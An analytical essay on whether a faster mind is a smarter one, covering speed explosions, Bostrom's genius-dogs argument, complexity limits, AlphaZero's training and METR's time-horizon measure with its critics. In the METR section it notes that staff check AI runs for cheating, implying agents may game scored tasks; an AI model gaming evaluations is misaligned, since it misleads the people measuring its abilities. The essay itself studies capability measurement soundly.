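But human scientists have to wait for experiments too, so the delay never puts the fast mind behind them. In a project like the protein design described earlier, with twelve weeks of thinking and a three-week test, the test cuts the fast mind's lead from 10,000-fold to fivefold, by Amdahl's law. During those three weeks, the mind can spend centuries of thought designing the next experiment and getting more out of the last one, and may then need fewer experiments. Kelly and his opponents disagree mainly about how many fewer it would need.

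Eliezer Yudkowsky's story "That Alien Message", published earlier in 2008, gives an extreme answer. In a world where the average IQ is 140, the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that turns out to be a message. Years pass between fragments, so a whole civilization can study each one at length. People work out the physics of the senders' world and learn that their own universe is a simulation. The senders think extremely slowly, and the people in the simulation eventually get them to make molecules that the people have designed. Yudkowsky argues that a good enough mind with enough time can learn far more from a tiny amount of data than we would expect.

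The story makes this vivid but can't show that it is true, since the author decides that the decoding succeeds. The people in the story also have a great deal of time, number in the billions, and are much cleverer than we are. In Bostrom's terms, they have advantages in speed, numbers and, to some extent, quality, so the story is poor evidence about an ordinary human mind that is merely fast.

There is also a need for observation that no amount of thought removes. Finding out ten independent yes-or-no facts that are still unknown takes at least ten bits of information from observation. A camera delivers millions of bits a second, but the bits have to be about the right thing, and video of a falling apple has no information about why cells age.

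The protein problem in Kelly's scenario has since supported both sides. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of most natural proteins well without a new experiment for each one, so existing data held more information than people had extracted from it. But AlphaFold learned from a very large collection of protein shapes that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

Kelly's argument doesn't support his closing assurance that readers could relax. He accepted that a machine of this kind would speed up science, hopefully by a lot, and would ask questions no human would ask. He denied that the results would be instant, but a mind doesn't have to produce instant results to be superhuman.

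### The slow corporation

It is hard to guess how much faster research would go with faster researchers, because nobody has seen it happen. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland instead asked how much worse a company would do with *slower* researchers. They imagined three AI companies with the same total computing power for experiments.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
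|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | nobody better than today's median | the usual mixture | all world-class |
| Progress in algorithms, compared with NormalCorp | a tenth at most | 1 | at least 10 times, best guess 20 |

The last row contains Greenblatt's guesses. Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve very little, because staff with one week could hardly plan an experiment, let alone learn from it and run another. AutomatedCorp differs from NormalCorp in roughly the way that NormalCorp differs from SlowCorp, so anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be crippled should expect AutomatedCorp to progress much faster than NormalCorp. Anyone who expects little from AutomatedCorp has to explain why extra speed would stop helping at just the speed human researchers happen to work.

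One possible explanation is that companies have already balanced their staff against their computers. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat, where a hundredth of the water greatly reduces the harvest but a hundred times as much on the same land barely increases it. They doubt that this balance matters much here, because the computing power available for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without the field getting stuck. They also imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than we do and have similar computers. The aliens could ask the same question about researchers who work at our speed, and would be wrong to conclude that their own pace was the useful maximum.

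The growth in computing power took over a decade, though, and researchers changed their methods as it happened. A company that suddenly lost 98% of its time would suffer much more than one that had always been slow and had automated its work accordingly. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates the harm of slowness, and with it the benefit of speed. Greenblatt and Lifland accept part of this, since people take time to get started and a week is an especially awkward length. AutomatedCorp would also have to adapt, but it would have 50 years to do so.

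The guess of a 20-fold speedup is modest given how much labour AutomatedCorp has. It has 50 times the working time and 50 times the staff, which makes 2,500 times as much labour, and the labour is better. The guess's proponents expect progress to be only 20 times faster because extra workers get in one another's way and everyone shares the same computers. Faster thinking also accounts for only part of the 50-fold increase in working time. About a factor of three comes from working around the clock, and some of the rest comes from better coordination. If the guess is about right, faster thinking would matter a great deal to research, but far less than the speed ratio suggests.

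### Speed explosion and intelligence explosion

AutomatedCorp's researchers keep the same speed throughout. If they could also design faster hardware for themselves, they would get faster. The philosopher David Chalmers examined this possibility in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) and distinguished it from the better-known idea of an intelligence explosion.

In an *intelligence explosion*, which is I. J. Good's idea, a machine designs a more intelligent machine, which designs one more intelligent still. In a *speed explosion*, a machine designs a faster machine, which completes the next design sooner. Suppose each generation needs two years of its own time to double the speed. The first doubling takes two years on the clock, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and the total is

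2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

The calculation that gives infinitely many generations of machines in four years assumes that each doubling is no harder than the last and that nothing has to happen at the outside world's pace. It also leaves out the maximum speed set by physics. If a factory needs three months to make each new generation of chips, the machines can't go through infinitely many generations in a finite time, and ten doublings, for a speed-up of about 1,000, take 6.5 years instead of four. Kelly's objection is therefore stronger against a speed explosion than against the claim that a fast mind would be superhuman.

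Chalmers pointed out that an intelligence explosion could happen without a speed explosion, and vice versa. He thought the two would work especially well together. If each generation is 10% more intelligent as well as faster, the tenth is about 2.4 times as intelligent as the first, and it arrives within four years because of the speed explosion.

An increase in speed is easier to make sense of than an increase in intelligence, because speed has a unit. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that if intelligence means having the whole range of human abilities, there may be no single quantity for a machine to increase by 10%. A speed explosion avoids that problem, but however long it ran, the last machine would have the same abilities as the first and would only use them faster. If the first machine had a dog's mind, as in Vinge's example, the last would still have only a dog's abilities.

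## Could enough time make up for any lack of ability?

In Vinge's example, a dog that thinks faster gains no human insight because extra time doesn't supply the abilities it lacks. This seems to contradict an argument from the theory of computation that a person with enough time and paper could do anything a superintelligence could do. Bostrom once extended that argument to poodles.

### A person with paper and patience

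In 1936 Alan Turing described a very simple kind of computer. A *Turing machine* reads one symbol at a time from a long tape, writes a symbol and moves one square, following a short table of rules. Some of these machines are *universal*, meaning they can carry out any program someone writes on the tape. The argument that enough time could make up for any lack of ability starts from the fact that a person with a pencil can follow such a table too.

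1. A person with enough paper, time and patience can carry out any program.
2. Some program can reproduce whatever a physical system, such as a brain or a machine, does.
3. A superintelligence would be a physical system, so some program reproduces what it does.
4. A person could therefore carry out that program and get the same results.
5. So the person and the superintelligence differ only in speed and memory.

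In *Genius dogs*, an email to a discussion list, Bostrom (1997) used the first four steps to argue that a person whose brain ran fast enough could be a superintelligence, "provided she run an appropriate program". The physicist Roger Penrose rejects the second step because he thinks the brain does things no program can do. Bostrom assumed that Penrose is wrong. He also guessed that the program might be simple enough to memorize, perhaps a few facts about the layout of a neural network and a simple learning rule. If not, the person could read it from paper.

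Reproducing even one ordinary person by hand calculation would take an enormous amount of time. Bostrom later estimated the brain's capacity at 10^14 to 10^17 operations a second. Someone doing one operation a second would need between three million and three billion years to work through one second of a single brain's activity. At a million times that speed, it would still take at least three years. Writing down one number for each of the brain's 5 × 10^14 synapses, with a thousand numbers to a sheet, would take a pile of paper about 50,000 kilometres high.

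Bostrom's thought experiment about genius dogs follows the same reasoning. Trainers teach twenty poodles the basic operations of a Turing machine, with coloured lights as input and a push of the paw as output. They then upload the dogs' brains to a gigantic computer, where the dogs run back and forth along a virtual tape that holds their instructions. Bored dogs make mistakes, but they don't all get bored at once, so the majority's answer counts and any dog that disagrees gets a virtual electric shock. The program on the tape could be a general learning algorithm or a simulation of a human genius.

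In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that humans, unlike dogs, are "universal explainers", able in principle to create any explanation that any other mind could create. Another mind might have more speed or memory, but people can extend both with technology, so he thinks no idea is permanently beyond us.

Deutsch's claim therefore needs more than the universality of computation. Trained poodles can carry out any program just as people can, so that ability can't be what enables people to explain things. He must also assume that the program human minds already run can produce every possible explanation. Science hasn't yet met an obvious limit, which is some evidence for this assumption, but people who take tests without a time limit still get stuck at different levels of difficulty. Deutsch could reply that they lacked interest or knowledge rather than capacity,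 and it is hard to think of an observation that would settle the matter.

### The program and whoever runs it

In his reply to Bostrom, *Re: Genius dogs* (1997), Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the program would be superintelligent but whoever ran it would not. He thought it made no difference whether a human, a dog, a robot or a computer ran it.

Yudkowsky compared Bostrom's mistake to one by the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagined a person in a room who knows no Chinese but follows rules for handling Chinese symbols so well that people outside think a native speaker is answering them. Since the person still doesn't understand Chinese, Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Yudkowsky thought both men looked for the intelligence in the person, when it belonged to the rules. Searle didn't find it in the person and decided there was none, while Bostrom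 credited the person with the intelligence of the rules.

One way to test this is to replace the parts one at a time. Replacing the poodles with a computer chip leaves the output the same, while replacing the program changes it completely, even though the poodles are just as clever as before. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) applies a similar test to the idea that a waterfall could count as playing chess because its states can be labelled as chess moves. To get moves out of the waterfall, somebody would have to translate each chess position into a state of the water, and the result back into a move. Aaronson expects that any such translation would have to solve the chess problem itself, and would play just as well without the waterfall.

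Bostrom could reply that someone who has learned long division can divide, although they too are following rules that somebody else devised. If a person could memorize the program, it might become one of their abilities in the same way. But a person who can divide knows what division is for and notices when an answer looks wrong. Someone simulating a brain by hand wouldn't even know what the brain was thinking about. They could read its answers at the end, but that wouldn't make them an expert any more than reading an expert's letter would.

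The disagreement depends on what "could do it" means. Bostrom needs only the weak reading, that the person could carry out the right program if somebody supplied it and time didn't matter. Yudkowsky means what the person can do with their own mind. He said the answer depends on how one defines intelligence. It is yes if intelligence means computing power and no if it means what he called "smartness". Deutsch needs something between the two, because his explainers may take as long as they like but have to create the explanations themselves.

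Aaronson offers a reason to reject the weak reading as an account of ability. A person can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win, although the rules determine the answer. He suggests that when we ask whether someone knows a language or a game, we often mean whether they have a method that gives answers in a reasonable time. By that standard, a person who needs three million years to imitate one second of thought can't do what the imitated mind does. He also asks whether pencil and paper should count as part of someone's ability if a computer wouldn't.

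On the weak reading, the argument still shows that, if its second step is true, a person could in principle work through anything a superintelligence could do, so there is no absolute barrier between the two. But the same is true of a poodle, so we can't infer anything from this about how intelligent the person is. The claim is too broad in the same way as Bostrom's indirect reach.

### How much a millionfold speed-up adds

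Even someone with the right program may not be able to wait for the answer. *Computational complexity theory* studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow as the problem gets bigger. Aaronson observes that the gaps between methods are often so large that we have to treat them as differences in kind. His examples are the gap between reading one 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book, and the gap between writing down a thousand-digit number and counting up to it.

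A search through *n* yes-or-no choices has 2^*n* possible combinations, because each choice doubles the number. A machine that becomes *s* times faster can therefore handle log₂ *s* more choices in the same time. A millionfold speedup adds about 19.9 choices. If the machine could previously try every combination of 40 choices in a day, it can now do the same for about 60.

| How the work grows | Example | Effect of a millionfold speed-up |
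|---|---|---|
| *n* | reading *n* pages | a million times as many pages |
| *n*² | multiplying two *n*-digit numbers by hand | 1,000 times as many digits |
| 2^*n* | trying every combination of *n* choices | 20 more choices |
| 35^*n* | following every line of play in chess | 4 more half-moves |

The last row assumes that a typical chess position allows 35 legal moves. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that the chess program Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second. In a minute it would examine 4.2 billion, enough to follow every possible line of play for six half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn). If it ran a million times faster, it would reach ten. Those four extra half-moves multiply the number of possible lines by 35^4, or about 1.5 million.

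Playing chess perfectly would take far longer. Aaronson estimates that it would require something like 10^60 steps, which would take more than 10^44 years at Stockfish's rate, or 10^38 years with the speed-up. The universe is about 1.4 × 10^10 years old.

### What a better method adds

Chess programs have never needed to follow every line, because a method called *alpha-beta search* gives exactly the same answer with much less work. Suppose White has found a move that guarantees at least a draw, and is now considering another. If Black has a reply that wins against the second move, White can reject that move without checking Black's other replies. If the program looks at the best moves first, the number of positions it must examine falls to roughly twice the square root of the full number.

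With the same 4.2 billion positions, alpha-beta search can look about twelve half-moves ahead in the best case. Exhaustive search on a machine a million times faster reaches only ten. To match alpha-beta at twelve half-moves, exhaustive search would need a machine nearly a billion times faster, and at twenty-four it would need one about 10^18 times faster. The advantage of a better method can keep growing as the problem gets harder, while a speed-up remains a fixed factor.

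Sometimes a better method makes nearly all the searching unnecessary. One of Aaronson's examples is the *pigeonhole principle*, that eleven pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only ten. A program could check this without counting by trying every arrangement. It would fill the ten holes in 3.6 million different ways, with the eleventh pigeon left over each time. With fifteen holes there are 1.3 trillion ways, so a millionfold speed-up would take this program from ten holes to fifteen. Someone who notices that there are more pigeons than holes has solved the problem for every number of holes. Researchers have proved that, for large classes of search methods, the number of steps this problem requires grows exponentially with the number of holes.

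The same question can also be hard or easy depending on what a person notices about it. Someone might take a while to work out whether 432,150 is divisible by anything other than 1 and itself, unless they notice that it ends in 0.

This is good evidence that speed can't always replace insight. But a superintelligence might not have a quick method for everything either. For many search problems, such as planning the shortest route through a long list of cities, nobody knows a method that avoids exponential growth in running time, and nearly all specialists believe that none exists. If they are right, a quality superintelligence would be stuck on the hardest cases too. Aaronson stresses that the problems specialists call intractable seem to be at least as hard for people as for computers. A more intelligent mind would have an advantage over a merely fast one on problems whose structure allows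 a shortcut that the fast mind hasn't found.

### Spending time on finding the method

The comparison so far assumes that the fast mind keeps using its first method. If it instead spends its extra time looking for a better one, the arithmetic above doesn't rule out its catching up.

A machine can't make up for a lack of ability by trying every possible program, because the number of programs grows exponentially with their length. There are 2^1000 programs that are 1,000 bits long, which is shorter than this paragraph. A machine that tested 10^18 programs every second for a hundred billion years would get through all those up to about 120 bits long. If it were a million times faster, it would reach about 140 bits.

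A search goes much faster if the searcher can tell when a guess is partly right. A lock with twenty dials has 10^20 combinations, but if each dial clicks when it reaches the correct digit, a burglar needs at most 200 tries. Aaronson uses similar reasoning to answer the objection that evolution is like a tornado assembling an aeroplane in a junkyard. The number of tornadoes needed grows exponentially with the number of parts, while evolution can often find good solutions in far fewer steps because it keeps partial improvements. Evolution produced the human brain, so at least one process without foresight has found a program for general intelligence. It took about four billion years, and Aaronson says nobody can yet calculate from first principles whether that was a reasonable time to expect.

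AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, used computation to find a better method. An empty Go board has 361 places to play, so at the start of a game, a millionfold speed-up would let an exhaustive search look only a little over two moves further ahead. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* how the program learned from the rules alone, without studying human games.

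1. A neural network, which starts with random settings, takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win.
2. A search uses these outputs to explore 1,600 continuations, mostly the promising ones. It usually finds a better move than the network's own first choice.
3. The program plays whole games against itself in this way.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its first choices move closer to the search's choices, and its estimates closer to the actual results.
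5. The better network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

Each cycle trains the network on the results of a slow search, so it can then produce some of those results almost instantly. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to 0.

In a later 40-day training run, AlphaGo Zero's larger network reached a rating of 3,055 by playing its first choice of move without any search. AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 using search and 176 graphics processors, was rated 3,144. With search, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Training had given the network judgement that earlier programs needed heavy searching to match, but thinking time during the game still added more than 2,100 points.

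AlphaGo Zero, which was self-taught, seems to have learned to play differently from humans, not just faster. The researchers trained a second network of the same design on games by strong human players. The second network was better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. AlphaGo Zero found several standard human corner sequences and later chose previously unknown variations over them. It was also surprisingly slow to learn ladders, a pattern of capture that human beginners pick up early.

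DeepMind then built AlphaZero, which used almost the same learning procedure for chess and for shogi, the Japanese form of chess. In 100 games of chess against Stockfish, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none, while examining only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Running AlphaZero's large neural network on a position took far more arithmetic than Stockfish's evaluation did, so the difference in total computing was smaller than these counts suggest. The two programs also used different hardware, so the match is better evidence of AlphaZero's greater skill in choosing what to examine than of greater efficiency in using computing power.

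### Four hours of training, and thousands of years of games

AlphaZero passed Stockfish's level after four hours of training, during which 5,000 of Google's specialized chips played games in parallel and another 64 updated the network. One chip would have needed about 2.3 years to play the same games. The version that played the match against Stockfish had trained for nine hours.

| Training run | Elapsed time | Games played | Chips playing them | Time one chip would need |
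|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, first run | 72 hours | 4.9 million | about 6,380 (estimate) | 52 years |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | 44 million | 5,000 | 5 years |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | 5,000 | 7 years |
| AlphaZero, Go | 34 hours | 21 million | 5,000 | 19 years |

The figure in the table comes from an outside estimate, *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*, because the AlphaGo Zero paper doesn't give the number of machines that played the training games. At 0.4 seconds a move and 211 moves a game, one machine would need 414 million seconds to play 4.9 million games. To finish in three days, DeepMind would have needed 1,595 machines working at once, each assumed to have four chips. Renting them would have cost about $3 million at 2018 prices.

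Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help* reported instead that AlphaGo Zero had only four processing units and played its 4.9 million games over three days. The program used four chips in matches, but at the speed above, four chips would have finished about 3,000 games in that time. The article also quotes David Silver, who led the work, saying that "algorithms matter much more" than people assume. That fairly describes the match, in which four chips beat a program running on 48, but it is misleading about the training, which depended on both algorithms and computing power.

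The four hours also don't include the researchers' work. DeepMind had been developing Go programs since at least 2015, and AlphaZero reused most of AlphaGo Zero's settings.

AlphaZero learned little from each game. If it played at a steady rate, it had played about 19 million games of chess when it passed Stockfish. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000, so the program needed roughly a hundred times as many. It got through them quickly because it played thousands of games at the same time, at 0.04 seconds a move. More chips would have produced the games sooner, but the updates to the network had to come one after another.

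Comparisons with human history exaggerate in a different way. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, wrote that the program accumulated thousands of years of human knowledge in a few days. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (2017) compared the three days with the game's "multi-millennia history". Those millennia are also elapsed time, and nobody worked on Go continuously throughout them. In labour terms, a thousand professionals playing one game a day among themselves would have taken about 27 years to play 4.9 million games, since each game needs two players. Their games would have been much better than the program's early ones, which were almost random. The comparison is right that the program rediscovered much of what people had learned about Go and then played better than any of them.

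Counting the time a single graphics card would need also makes the machine's training sound very long. A message in *Zero performance*, a thread on a mailing list for people who write Go-playing programs, gives 9.3 seconds a move for a good card of the time. At 200 moves a game, one such card would need about 1,700 years to play the 29 million games of AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run. The program would be equally intelligent whether those games took 1,700 years or 40 days.

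These programs show that computation can make up for a lack of skill under favourable conditions. The researchers gave them the exact rules, so they could simulate any game perfectly without waiting for anything in the outside world. Every game also ended in a clear result, which gave the programs feedback, as the clicks did in the lock example. Most research problems offer neither advantage. People also designed the learning procedure, and the programs couldn't replace it with a better one. Their skill was also narrow. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess can't play Go well, and that DeepMind trained a separate one for each game.

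## Human working time as a measure of what machines can do

Go programs can be rated by playing one another, but programs that write software or analyse data have no opponent, and their test scores depend on which questions the tester chose. The non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) therefore ranks tasks by how long skilled people take to do them, and estimates the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure, and many people now cite it as evidence that machines can do hours or days of human work.

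A system's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a statistical model predicts the system will complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR means it as a measure of task difficulty, not of the system's speed, even though it is expressed in hours.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

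1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a result that a program can score.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI system will get. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.
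3. It gives the AI system a set of tools and runs it six times on each task, with a limit on time and on the amount of text. Staff check the runs for cheating.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
5. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Because of the logarithm, going from one hour to two is the same size of step as going from ten to twenty. The curve is *logistic*, an S shape that falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards 0% on very long ones. One way to write it is

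P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b determines how steeply success falls.

Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025 that newer models have since overtaken, is a convenient historical example. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR put its horizon at 289 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%. The odds of failure are one to four at 27 minutes and even at 289 minutes. They quadruple over 3.4 doublings in task length, so each doubling multiplies them by about 1.5 (b is about 0.58). A 16-hour task is 1.7 doublings longer than a 289-minute one, which doubles the odds of failure to two to one. The model should therefore succeed about 33% of the time.

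| Human time for the task | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 92% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

The model, with a horizon of nearly five hours, completed some much longer tasks but would still fail more than one in four of the one-hour tasks.

The 50% figure also combines uncertainty about whether the model can do a task at all with uncertainty about whether it will succeed on a given attempt. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would help only with the tasks that had mixed results.

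All these figures are imprecise. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. The estimates have also been revised while the model stayed the same. In January 2026, METR released a new version of the test with 228 tasks instead of 170, and its estimate rose to 5 hours 20 minutes (METR, 2026). METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the data file's October values as about 4.9 hours at 50% and 49 minutes at 80%. Those values imply a 29% chance of success on a 16-hour task, instead of 33%.

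### What the hours do not measure

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long an AI agent can work or how long it needs. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They often write a program in one go where a person would write a little, test it and revise, and they have less to look up. METR gives no exact ratio because the ratio varies greatly with the setup and the company running the model.

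Suppose a model with a five-hour horizon takes one hour to do a task that takes a person five hours. Its speed ratio is 5. On chips that run it ten times faster, the model needs six minutes and the ratio is 50. Its horizon is still five hours, because it solves the same tasks as before, apart from any on which it used to run out of time. A slower model that solves harder tasks would have a longer horizon and a smaller speed ratio.

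The speed ratio also counts only successful attempts. If the one-hour attempt succeeds half the time, failures are obvious, and each new attempt has the same chance of success, then a success takes two hours on average and the ratio drops from 5 to 2.5. A task at which the model always fails has no speed ratio.

A long time horizon also does not make a system superhuman at these tasks. METR needs a human completion time for every task, so it cannot include a problem that no person could solve. A system that completed every task in the collection would be doing what skilled professionals can do, perhaps faster.

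### One long task and many short ones

METR requires a task to be one coherent piece of work that nobody can easily divide. Under this rule, solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task. The same rule applies to searching for a few facts in ten million words of text, because many people, or many copies of a program, could split the search.

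The rule separates the amount of work from its difficulty. On the curve above, Opus 4.5 would solve about 710 of the 1,000 one-hour problems. That would replace roughly 710 hours of human labour, which could accurately be described as four months of work. But the same curve gives it only about a 4% chance of completing a single task that takes a person 1,000 hours, and METR has never tested the model on a task nearly that long. Without the rule, a tester could extend any system's horizon as far as they liked by adding more problems.

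Several of the claims about years of work are about volume. When 950 Claude agents searched a database for unusual genes, each gene was a fairly short job, and the total was large because there were more than 200,000 genes. A laboratory may care only about that total. But in such cases the hours saved are evidence of how many copies ran, and the difficulty of the hardest single step is better evidence of ability.

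METR's example of a real multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. The rule about splitting doesn't fully capture this, because long division to a million places is also hard to split and would take a person years, yet a schoolchild could do every step. Some serial tasks are long because the worker has to keep learning from earlier steps, and ENIAC was useless for these. It was very good at serial tasks that are long only because they have many steps.

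Opus 4.5's chance of success falls much more gradually with task length than it would if METR's tasks were simple chains, with the same risk of a fatal mistake in every hour of work. If they were chains, its chance of success would halve with every additional 289 minutes. It would complete only 10% of 16-hour tasks instead of 33%, and its 80% horizon would be 93 minutes instead of 27. The corrected figures also give a flatter curve, with an 80% horizon of 49 minutes where a chain would give about 95. The most likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ a lot in how hard they are for the model, as GPT-5's three groups suggest. So even among these tasks, which METR chose and checked for the purpose, human time is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for a machine.

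### Whether longer tasks are harder

Thorndike would have objected to using time at all, since by his definition of difficulty, a long column of numbers is no harder to add up than a short one. METR's measure relies on longer tasks usually being harder. This holds to a useful extent in software, where models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer.

Time horizons can differ greatly between kinds of work. A METR post on the measure's limitations reports that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models see poorly. A model with a five-hour horizon in software might therefore have a horizon of three to eight minutes for clicking through menus. For making coffee in a real kitchen, the post puts the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September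 2025, at about two minutes. These tasks take people little time because they can easily find a button or a coffee filter, but that time doesn't include the years of practice that made seeing and grasping easy.

Price is no better a guide on SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI test built from freelance programming jobs. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of completing it, even though the price ought to reflect the hours the job takes. The METR author says he still doesn't know why.

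METR also found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks, and that their scores drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automated tests. A colleague might refuse to merge code that passes every test. Most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score, and METR says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs.

The times METR uses come from professionals who have never seen the project before. METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knows the code would be faster, by as much as ten times according to an estimate Naam cites in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At that extreme, an AI system that replaces ten hours of a newcomer's work saves only one hour for the person who normally does the job.

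### Critics of the human times and the 50% standard

Witkin makes the most sweeping criticism in *Against the METR graph*. He thinks the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers. He objects that the tasks are unrealistic, quoting Kwa and colleagues' own list of how the tasks differ from real work: automatic scoring, nobody else to cooperate or compete with, few limits on resources, and little punishment for mistakes. He also objects that the human times come from a very small and biased group of the researchers' peers.

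METR accepts most of the first complaint, which is a good reason not to use a time horizon measured on software tasks to predict how well a model would do a law firm's work. But "almost nothing" is too strong, because a model's results on a couple of hundred well-specified programming jobs are some help in deciding whether to give it a similar job.

The complaint about the people matters more for estimating a single model's horizon than for estimating how fast horizons grow. METR describes its contractors as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of them from universities in the world's top 100. Top engineers would be faster, which would make the horizons shorter. But if every human time were too long by the same factor, every model's horizon would be too long by that factor, and the rate of growth from one model to the next would stay the same.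 The METR author regards that rate as the main result and the horizon of any single model as much less certain.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, redid the calculation to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported 16 hours could be 7 or 37. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that would also change the growth rate.

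The long tasks are a particular worry because METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in the January 2026 version that take eight hours or more. Cost is an obvious obstacle, since timing three people on each of thirty 40-hour tasks would take 3,600 hours, or $360,000 at $100 an hour, even if nobody failed. Suppose METR's estimates for long tasks are twice the time people would need, while its measured times for shorter ones are right. A series of models that seemed to progress from four-hour tasks to sixteen-hour tasks would then have progressed only from four hours to eight, which is one doubling instead of two. This error would hardly matter over the whole history of the measure, in which task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, but it could matter a good deal for claims that progress has recently sped up.

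There is also an argument that METR underrates the machines because it discards people's failed attempts when it calculates how long a task takes. If half the qualified people who try an eight-hour task fail, a machine that completes it half the time is doing as well as they are. ErnestScribbler found that taking the failures into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The METR author replies that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. He agrees that treating their failures as a sign of longer tasks would increase the measured lengths, and he defends METR's choice mainly because METR has applied it consistently. That consistency is enough for comparing models with one another, but showing that a model is as good as professionals also requires the professionals' success rate, measured under the same conditions.

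Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects to the 50% success threshold. He points out that the main weakness of these systems is reliability, which a measure that allows failure half the time doesn't test. How much this matters depends on the work. A 50% chance of finding a proof is valuable if a program can check the proof, but some jobs are worth automating only if the machine succeeds at least 98% of the time, as the METR author acknowledges.

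METR can't simply switch to a 99% horizon. The author estimates that this would take about 300 very different tasks in every range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If scoring mistakes made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model would never reach 99%, and its horizon would be zero. Extending the curve for Opus 4.5 that far gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, but this figure reflects the shape of the curve more than the model's ability.

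### Readings since the start of 2026

Horizons have grown fast. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In METR's January figures, horizons doubled about every seven months over the whole period since 2019, but every 89 days for models released since 2024.

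The same growth has made the newest estimates the least certain, because METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, and its confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy".

In May 2026, METR listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* said the model could complete some tasks that would take skilled people about 16 hours. That understates the result, since Opus 4.5 should already have managed about a third of such tasks. Naam puts Mythos Preview's horizon at about four hours for 80% success. Marcus is therefore right that the model had not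 exhausted METR's tasks by this stricter standard, though by the usual standard its horizon was too long for METR to measure reliably.

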